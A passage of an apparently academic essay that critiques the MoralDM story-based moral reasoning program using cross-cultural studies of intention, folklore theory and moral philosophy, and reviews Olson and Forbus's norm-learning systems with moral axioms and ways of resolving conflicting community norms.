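Dehghani defends MoralDM's emphasis on intention by citing a writer on Islam who treats intention as the criterion for value judgements. The writer is stating doctrine, and research in other societies suggests that people's everyday judgements may differ from it.

McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, compared indigenous Fijians from Yasawa Island, Fijians of Indian descent, and North Americans. Yasawan customs discourage speculation about what other people are thinking, a norm anthropologists call opacity of mind. Fijians of Indian descent, like the Yasawans, put great weight on family and community, but they have no such norm. Participants judged stories about harm, theft, poisoning, broken taboos and failures to cooperate. A person who judges mainly by intention should condemn a failed attempt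 to cause harm more severely than harm caused by accident.

Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, once for how good or bad it was and once for how much reward or punishment it deserved. The table shows how average ratings differed between failed attempts and accidents.

| Group | People | Good or bad | Reward or punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 151 | 0.20 better | 0.15 more lenient |
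| Indo-Fijians | 219 | 0.85 worse | 0.55 harsher |
| North Americans | 561 | 0.50 worse | 0.46 harsher |

The Yasawans still judged deliberate, successful harm the most severely, so they considered intention but gave more weight to the result. Their difference on punishment was small and became statistically uncertain in an alternative analysis. The Indo-Fijians are also community-minded but weighed intention differently, so a modeller who set that weight from a broad label such as "collectivist" would get at least one of the two groups wrong.

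In a second study, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want, and then judged similar stories. After listing thoughts, the Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than after listing actions, and nearly one point more deserving of punishment. The Canadians showed no clear effect. McNamara and colleagues conclude that the Yasawans' focus on outcomes depends partly on how readily they think about minds. The result also means that a questionnaire used to test a model can change the judgements it is supposed to record.

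Religious doctrine was a poor guide to judgement in the same population. McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues (2021), in *God's mind on morality*, found that indigenous Fijians described the Christian God as caring about people's inner states but expected him to emphasise outcomes when judging an act, as they did themselves. Similarly, many Iranians could know and sincerely believe an Islamic teaching about intention without it determining how they judge a wrestler.

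It would be a mistake to rank whole cultures by how much they care about intention. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, compared eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. In one of their cases, a man puts insecticide in a water supply, either knowing it is poisonous or believing it is safe. People in Los Angeles largely excused honest mistakes, while people in some other societies judged them almost as severely as deliberate harm. But Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence. The weight of intention also varied as much between kinds of offence as between societies. In parts of Madagascar, for example, people believe that incest brings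 disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they readily distinguish an accident from malice when somebody breaks a neighbour's bucket.

Neither comparison included Iranians, and both were about harm rather than generosity, so they don't show that MoralDM is wrong about Iran. They do show that a modeller should measure how much weight people give to intention in each kind of story. The modeller could do this with two new versions of the wrestler's tale. In one, Pourya Vali loses on purpose, but a dishonest organiser keeps the prize and the athlete gets nothing. In the other, Pourya Vali tries to win but slips, and the athlete wins and buys his house. Under MoralDM's encoding, only the first version's loss has moral worth. If a community admires Pourya Vali much more in the first version, the encoding suits that community, but if the gap is small, the encoding leaves out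 something the community cares about.

The question respondents answer also matters. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people give mental states different weight depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. MoralDM labels Pourya Vali's intention as having high moral value, while the students answered a question about what Ali should do. Someone can think it admirable to throw a match for a poor opponent without thinking that Ali ought to do it, so a test of the model should include questions about both judgements.

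### A protocol for a fair test

The Iranian simulation used stories, variants and answers that its designer already knew. A stronger test would follow these steps:

1. Fix the stories, encodings, rules, thresholds and any prompts, and publish the program's answers before collecting people's.
2. Use stories and dilemmas that played no part in building the program. Hold back whole tales, because another telling of Pourya Vali's match is hardly a new story.
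3. Recruit new respondents, and ask them in their own language what happened, what the character intended, what he should do and why.
4. Run the program with the community's stories, with no stories, and with another community's stories.
5. Report the majority, the spread and the shift for each subgroup as well as for the whole sample.
6. Compare the program's errors with the disagreement among people.

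Asking respondents what happened shows when their verdicts and the program's rest on different facts. The Yasawans, for instance, rated the accidents in the stories as neither clearly deliberate nor clearly accidental, although the text stated what the person knew. Asking respondents for their reasons after the verdict shows when they and the program agree only by coincidence, as in the Americans' apparent agreement with MoralDM about winning.

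The program should also record whether each answer came from a story or from a fallback rule, so that a researcher can score the two kinds separately. Otherwise, a fallback answer that happens to match people's judgements could be counted as a successful analogy.

#### The three libraries

Running the model without stories measures what its rules contribute or, for a language model, what its training data contributes. The collection from another community should be about as large as the first community's and include some tales of sacrifice. Comparing the runs then distinguishes between several explanations that a single score could not separate.

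| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The community's own stories give the best predictions | something specific to those stories helps |
| Both collections do equally well, and better than none | the communities share the norm, or any tale of sacrifice pushes the program towards sacrifice |
| The program does equally well without stories | its rules or training data already produce the answers |
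| Both collections make it worse | the program is applying stories where they don't belong |

The shift can distinguish between the two explanations in the second row. If a shared norm about helping the needy is the right explanation, the foreign stories should raise support for losing mainly in the marriage version, whereas a general push towards sacrifice would raise it in both versions.

#### Subgroups and comparisons between societies

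Pooling can hide a small group's verdicts as easily as its stories. If 75 per cent of 80 townspeople but only 30 per cent of 20 valley people want Ali to lose, overall support is 66 per cent. A program that recommends losing then agrees with the majority overall but disagrees with most of the valley people.

Comparing scores between societies is even riskier, because people in some places avoid the ends of a rating scale. McNamara and colleagues warn that they cannot separate this habit from real moral differences in their own ratings. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* goes further, suggesting that more ethnographic detail would have cast serious doubt on whether scores from different societies can be compared at all. Comparisons within one group are safer because, if the same people rate the marriage version and the clothes version, a general reluctance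 to use extreme ratings affects both.

#### The limit set by human disagreement

Since people disagree, a program that gives one answer per case cannot agree with everybody. Across the six variants for which Dehghani states an output, a program that always chose the more popular option would match an average of 67.5 per cent of the students' answers. This is the highest score any such program could get, so it is a fairer standard for MoralDM than 100 per cent. MoralDM matches 60.5 per cent, but this is much less impressive given that a program that always recommended sacrifice would match 61.5 per cent.

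Sampling error limits how precisely researchers can check predicted percentages. Researchers with 90 respondents per variant can split them at random into halves of 45 and see how well one half predicts the other. If the true level of support is about 70 per cent, the halves will typically differ by about eight points. A program that comes within about eight points of one half therefore predicts it as well as a second group of 45 people would. To test for smaller errors, researchers need more respondents.

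## Deciding which learned norms to accept

A program could predict exactly how Iranian students will judge Ali's match without determining whether Ali ought to lose it. A norm learned from Pourya Vali's story might support any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise: people tell the story to praise the act | Tellers hold up Pourya Vali's defeat as admirable | what tellers and listeners say about the act, and when they tell the story |
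| Approval: people in the community approve of the act | Most Iranians think a champion should lose to a needier opponent | answers about the act itself, from a sample of the community, without mentioning the story |
| Rightness: the act is right | Ali ought to lose | moral reasons that stand up to objections, especially from people who would bear the cost |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. People enjoy stories about acts they would condemn in a neighbour, and whole communities have approved of things that were wrong. A case library can easily make these claims hard to tell apart, because it stores what the hero did and perhaps a label marking it as good. In the wrestler's case, the encoder, not a teller, supplied that label.

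### Stories about what not to do

A character's act can be an example to follow, a warning or a joke. In the fable of the ass, the fox and the lion, the fox makes the important choices, so a program that treated those choices as precedents would learn that betraying a friend is acceptable.

*Four Functions of Folklore* (Bascom, 1954) describes many tales that conflict with their tellers' norms. The Zuni of New Mexico told stories in which parents abandon newborn babies and people kill over a slight. Yet the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, who published a collection of these tales in 1935, reported that abandoning children was alien to Zuni culture and that killings were so rare that nobody remembered one. She thought such tales worked like daydreams, in which people took revenge that they could not take in Zuni life.

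Trickster tales cause a different problem. The Jicarilla Apache required a man to avoid his mother-in-law, and they told a tale about the trickster Coyote and his mother-in-law. The Lipan Apache had no such rule, and their Coyote tales have no episode in which he violates her. The comparison is too small to prove much, but it suggests that the tale depends on the rule Coyote breaks. If so, the tale is evidence of a norm against what Coyote does.

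Ashanti storytellers in West Africa mocked chiefs, gods and the sick. A listener told the anthropologist Robert Rattray that in everyday life nobody was allowed to laugh at a man with yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, but that it was good for everyone to laugh at such things during storytelling. A teller with a grievance would also announce beforehand that his tale was make-believe. A modeller who read a transcript without knowing this could mistake permitted mockery for approval of cruelty. Other African tales end in a dilemma with no correct answer, and the library should store these without a verdict.

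Bascom wanted collectors to record the setting of each telling and whether people believe the tale. A speaker can use the same words for different purposes. The Yoruba proverb "No matter how small the needle, a chicken cannot swallow it" can be a threat to a powerful enemy or advice to a friend who is bullying someone weaker.

Tellers may agree that a story praises its hero but disagree about why. Some, for example, read Pourya Vali's defeat as generosity and others as modesty. Leela Prasad's book *Poetics of Conduct* (2007) examines how such interpretations gain authority among Brahmins in Sringeri, a pilgrimage town in south-west India with an ancient monastery. According to Devarajan's (2010) review of the book, Prasad found that people there draw moral knowledge from improvised storytelling as well as from scripture and the monastery. They often call this knowledge *shastra*, the word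 for an authoritative treatise, which gives a personal interpretation the standing of a text. In the abstract of the lecture *Finding Harmony*, Prasad adds that a sense of what is appropriate affects how morally persuasive a story is.

Devarajan complains that the book translates few passages from the treatises and does too little to analyse how residents differ. A modeller who recorded only "the *shastra* forbids it", without the text or the speaker's name, would have the same two problems.

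### When a story is famous because somebody promoted it

A story's fame is weak evidence that people approve of its norm. The Iranian state has long publicised the story of Hossein, the boy soldier, and in the surface variants more students recalled it than recalled Pourya Vali's. But far fewer chose to die for their city than chose to help a needy opponent, as Pourya Vali did. A program that ranked norms by how many people know the story would put these two in the opposite order.

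The students who rejected the sacrifice did not necessarily disapprove of Hossein. Dying is a much greater sacrifice than losing a match, and people can admire it without thinking that anybody has to make it. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. To identify them, researchers could ask people whether it would be wrong for Hossein to sacrifice himself, whether it would be wrong for him not to, and whether they would admire him for doing it.

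Researchers should also question respondents in private, because people may hesitate to criticise a national hero in front of others. Comparing people who learned the story at school with people who did not would give some idea of how much promotion affects approval. Approval that results from promotion still counts, but it may fade when the promotion stops.

### From what people approve of to what is right

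In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "Most of the students think Ali should lose" is a statement about what is. To conclude that Ali should lose, we need another premise, such as "Ali should do whatever most students think he should", and surveying more students cannot establish it. That premise is hard to believe as a general principle. For more than a century, for example, most Americans who regarded voting as a basic right saw no need to extend it to women.

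The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that facts can support evaluations. In *After Virtue* (1981), he pointed out that a watch that keeps terrible time is a bad watch, because we know what watches are for. He argued that older moral traditions understood people in a similar way, through roles with purposes, and that people learn these roles from stories. If part of being a champion in the Iranian tradition is to use one's strength for the weak, the fact that Ali is a champion gives him a reason to help his opponent.

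A story can give people a reason to act by giving them a role, but someone still has to judge whether the role is a good one, because traditions also give people the roles of servant and outcast. MacIntyre described a living tradition as a continuing argument about the goods it pursues, so he would probably not have accepted a fixed set of encoded stories as a living tradition.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended reasoning from precedents in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Catholic theologians used casuistry widely in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They started from cases with a clear verdict and moved gradually to harder ones, asking each time whether the changed circumstances mattered. While working with an American commission on research ethics in the 1970s, Jonsen and Toulmin both noticed that members often agreed about particular cases but disagreed about the principles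 behind them. If judgements about cases are more secure than moral theories, a library of cases may be a better foundation than a list of rules.

MoralDM's method is similar to casuistry, except that casuists have to defend their choice of starting case, while MoralDM uses whatever cases somebody has stored. In the 1650s, Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of excusing even duels by redescribing what the duellist intended. MoralDM has the same weakness, because its verdict on Ali depends on which intentions its rules count as morally valuable.

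### Relativism and universal principles

A relativist answers Hume more simply, by saying that "right" only means "approved of in this community". On this view, an accurate model of what the community approves of is also a model of what is right, and outsiders have no neutral standard for correcting it.

This relativist answer has two serious problems. It implies that a reformer is wrong by definition until she has persuaded most of her neighbours, at which point she becomes right. Ali also belongs to several communities, such as his city, his religion and the world of competitive table tennis, and the relativist cannot tell him which one's approval counts.

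Relativists often cite the variety of moral beliefs. In *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) review the evidence and argue that psychologists have underestimated this variety by searching for universal principles. They first criticize Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which puts reasoning from universal principles at the top. A review of studies in 27 cultural groups found no reasoning at the highest level in any of the eight traditional village or tribal societies. In another study, Buddhist monks from Ladakh scored lower than laypeople, which suggests that the scale misses something about how monks think.

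There is also evidence that cultures give different weight to personal ties. The psychologist Joan Miller asked Indians and Americans about a man who can get to his best friend's wedding with the rings only by stealing a train ticket. Among the Indian adults, 91 per cent said he should steal it, compared with 46 per cent of the Americans, although the Indians were no less likely to regard stealing as wrong in general. Similarly, in Ali's case, the Iranians were more willing than the Americans to put a person's need above a rule.

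Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that people everywhere may have concepts such as harm and justice available but use them to different degrees and for different purposes. This psychological claim does not establish relativism. Communities can disagree because one is mistaken, and they can also agree on something false.

The same review supports the objection that communities pass on unjust norms. Sachdeva and colleagues write that the higher castes in the Indian caste system define morality in ways that justify their own position, and that what is moral for them may not be moral for people below them. Stories and sayings can help maintain such an order. Bascom lists justifying institutions and enforcing conformity among the main functions of folklore, and mentions proverbs used to advise dissatisfied people to be content with their lot. A model that learned from these proverbs might represent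 a community's norms accurately and still advise a badly treated servant to stay where he is.

Folklore can also express protest. An Ashanti slave could use a tale to expose a cruel master, as long as he named nobody. A library can capture some of a community's own objections to its norms by including such tales, but only if the collector has talked to the people who tell them.

### Learning norms from instructions

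Instructions are easier to learn from than stories because they state the norm. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a program that learns from sentences such as "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal". It stores each norm as a frame with four slots: behaviour, context, evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and prevalence (from "never" to "continuously"). The first example fills the evaluation slot and the second fills the prevalence slot, so the program can learn that theft happens without concluding that people allow it.

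This separates what people do from what they say one should do. But the evaluation slot still records only whether the speakers approve of an act, not whether the act is right. It also has no value for supererogatory acts, which are good but not required. The program maps "should" to "obligatory", so it would record "Ali should lose" as a duty even if the speaker only meant that losing would be admirable.

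Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that state norms and 135 that do not. It found a norm in all of the first group and in four of the second, then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. They had chosen, simplified or written the sentences themselves, so the test shows only that the program can extract and remember explicit instructions. One of the sentences it was supposed to ignore was "Karli yelled in the library", which reports what somebody did. The wrestler's tale consists almost entirely of such sentences. Olson and Forbus leave learning from stories to future work.

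The program's way of combining testimony creates a problem for divided communities. For each statement, the program gives a weight of 0.9 to the evaluation expressed and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It then combines statements using Dempster's rule, which multiplies their weights, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Suppose one person says that a champion must lose to a needier opponent and another says that he must not. The contradictory combination has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Discarding it leaves 0.09 for "obligatory", 0.09 for "impermissible" and 0.01 uncommitted, which become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05 after rescaling.

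If one more person says that he must lose, the figure for "obligatory" rises to 0.91, which is enough for the program to accept the norm. A majority of one would also be enough in a larger group, since the formula still gives 0.91 with 46 people on one side and 45 on the other. Giving each statement less weight would raise the majority required, but the result would still depend on the difference between the two counts, not on their proportion. The rule suits cases where several witnesses report a single fact, but when speakers hold different norms, it makes an almost evenly split community look nearly unanimous.

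Olson and Forbus acknowledge that the program cannot criticise what it learns, which could include racial stereotypes or outdated ideas about gender. Olson (2022) sees the same flaw in all systems that learn norms purely from examples or testimony, including his own. He cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive views from Twitter users, and argues that the ideals of such systems will change with fashion.

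### Five axioms and an inverted world

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) added five axioms that teaching cannot override. Four forbid harming an agent, being unfair, hindering someone's freedom, and hindering access to resources. The fifth requires helping.

To determine whether someone may kick a dog, for example, the program first constructs a hypothetical case. Its knowledge base states that dogs are agents and that kicking an agent harms it. The case therefore falls under the axiom against harm, and the program records the act as impermissible. It uses what people have taught it only where no axiom applies, so it will still classify kicking a dog as impermissible no matter how many people recommend it.

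For the test, Olson and Forbus took 133 descriptions of misbehaviour from psychological studies and reversed the verdicts. In this "Inverted World", people must hit one another and eat with their fingers. A good learner should reject the first norm as immoral and adopt the second as a harmless local custom. Removing duplicates left 109 items. The table shows how many each version of the program judged correctly.

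| Type of item | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition (27) | 27 | 0 |
| Moral, based on the duty to help (7) | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional (75) | 74 | 75 |

The axioms blocked every harmful norm that conflicted with a prohibition and hardly interfered with learning customs. The only custom the program wrongly rejected was talking back to a teacher, which its knowledge base linked to harm.

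The six failures all involved helping, and they follow from the logic. A prohibition extends to more specific acts, so a ban on harming includes a ban on kicking. But a duty to help does not require any particular kind of help, so the program could not reject the teaching that one should not help an injured person. This is a serious gap for a model of the wrestler's story, because the axioms might stop the program from learning cruelty but would not stop it from learning that champions have no duty to help the needy.

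The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the comparison was easy because the version without axioms had learned only from the reversed verdicts and was bound to fail the moral items. Where the original studies disagreed about whether an item was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to match their axioms. The scores therefore partly measure whether the program follows the axioms, and cannot show that the axioms are right.

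### Who chooses the axioms?

Olson and Forbus chose them, inspired by Kohlberg and by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who distinguished moral rules from conventions. Olson and Forbus hold that moral principles are universal and that some societies' moral beliefs are wrong. They contrast this view with MoralDM, which treats principles as cultural.

Sachdeva and colleagues review evidence against the distinction between moral and conventional rules, on which the axioms depend. Korean kindergartners thought breaking either kind of rule was impermissible. In Bhubaneswar in eastern India, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found no rule that residents treated as purely conventional. People can overlook a real distinction, so this evidence does not refute the axioms, but anyone who builds them into a program is taking one side in a moral disagreement.

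Even people who accept the axiom against harm can disagree about whom it protects. Jain monks must not harm microorganisms, whereas for the Gahuku-Gama of New Guinea, killing a member of a rival clan could be a duty. In Olson and Forbus's program, the knowledge base lists what counts as an agent and what counts as harm, so someone who edited those facts could get around the axiom without changing it. Olson and Forbus discuss a Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is immoral because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus would accept this belief as a convention at most, but their disagreement with those Brahmins is about whether a soul can suffer harm, since both think harm is wrong.

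The axioms bring back some of the rules that stories were supposed to replace, and they can conflict with the stories. If the knowledge base classed throwing a match as unfair, the program would forbid Ali to lose on purpose, however many people admired Pourya Vali. The axiom against harm has no exception for war, so it would also prohibit Hossein's attack on the tank.

Axioms can conflict with one another too. A surgeon with a duty to cure a patient must cut him, which is a kind of harm. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions as signs of real dilemmas, and suggest resolving some of them by comparing degrees of harm. An approach much like casuistry could use a few axioms to rule out the worst norms, and stories as precedents for how a community decides when two good principles conflict.

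### When stories or groups conflict

Suppose an Iranian champion is about to play a poorer American. Judging by the students' answers, many Iranians would want the champion to lose, but hardly any Americans would. Collecting more stories from each side would clarify the disagreement but not resolve it.

A program must at least keep track of who holds which norm. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) define a norm as a particular agent's evaluation of a behaviour in a context, such as Leo's belief that cooking in the morning is impermissible. They also give axioms that state common strategies for resolving conflicts between norms. Once the program records the holders, its designer has four main options for deciding which norms to accept.

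The most cautious option is only to describe the norms. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* defines descriptive ethics as the science of analysing a population's norms, and a program could do only that. It would tell the champion what share of each group wants him to lose and which stories they cite. This claims no more than the evidence supports, and it suits research and most advice. But it doesn't help a machine that has to act without waiting for a person, and some users will treat a percentage as an instruction anyway.

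Asking the user works best when the consequences fall mostly on the user. The program could show the champion a story about generosity and another about honest competition, then let him decide. But spectators and other players also have an interest in an honest match, and he might choose whichever story he could use to justify what he already wanted to do.

When a decision affects many people, the designer can let a panel of community members make it. A panel drawn only from the higher castes would probably confirm the norms that benefit them, so the panel should include people whom a norm disadvantages. It should also publish its disagreements and be able to change its mind. If two communities are involved, somebody must also decide which has authority. For a match between players from two countries, the tournament rules that both players accepted are a better starting point than either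 country's folktales.

Finally, the designer can set limits by refusing to apply certain norms, no matter who approves of them. Of the four options, only this one protects people whom both the user and the majority are willing to harm. These limits are the designer's own moral judgements, so they should be few, and the designer should publish them with reasons and let people challenge them. It also helps to test them on the story library first. If a limit implies that Pourya Vali acted wrongly, the designer should re-examine both the limit and the story.

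These options can be combined. Limits can cover serious harm to people who have not agreed to it, members can decide on shared rules, and users can make choices that mainly affect themselves. For Ali, the program might report that the tournament forbids throwing matches, that many Iranians would still want him to lose, and that his opponent might not want to win that way.
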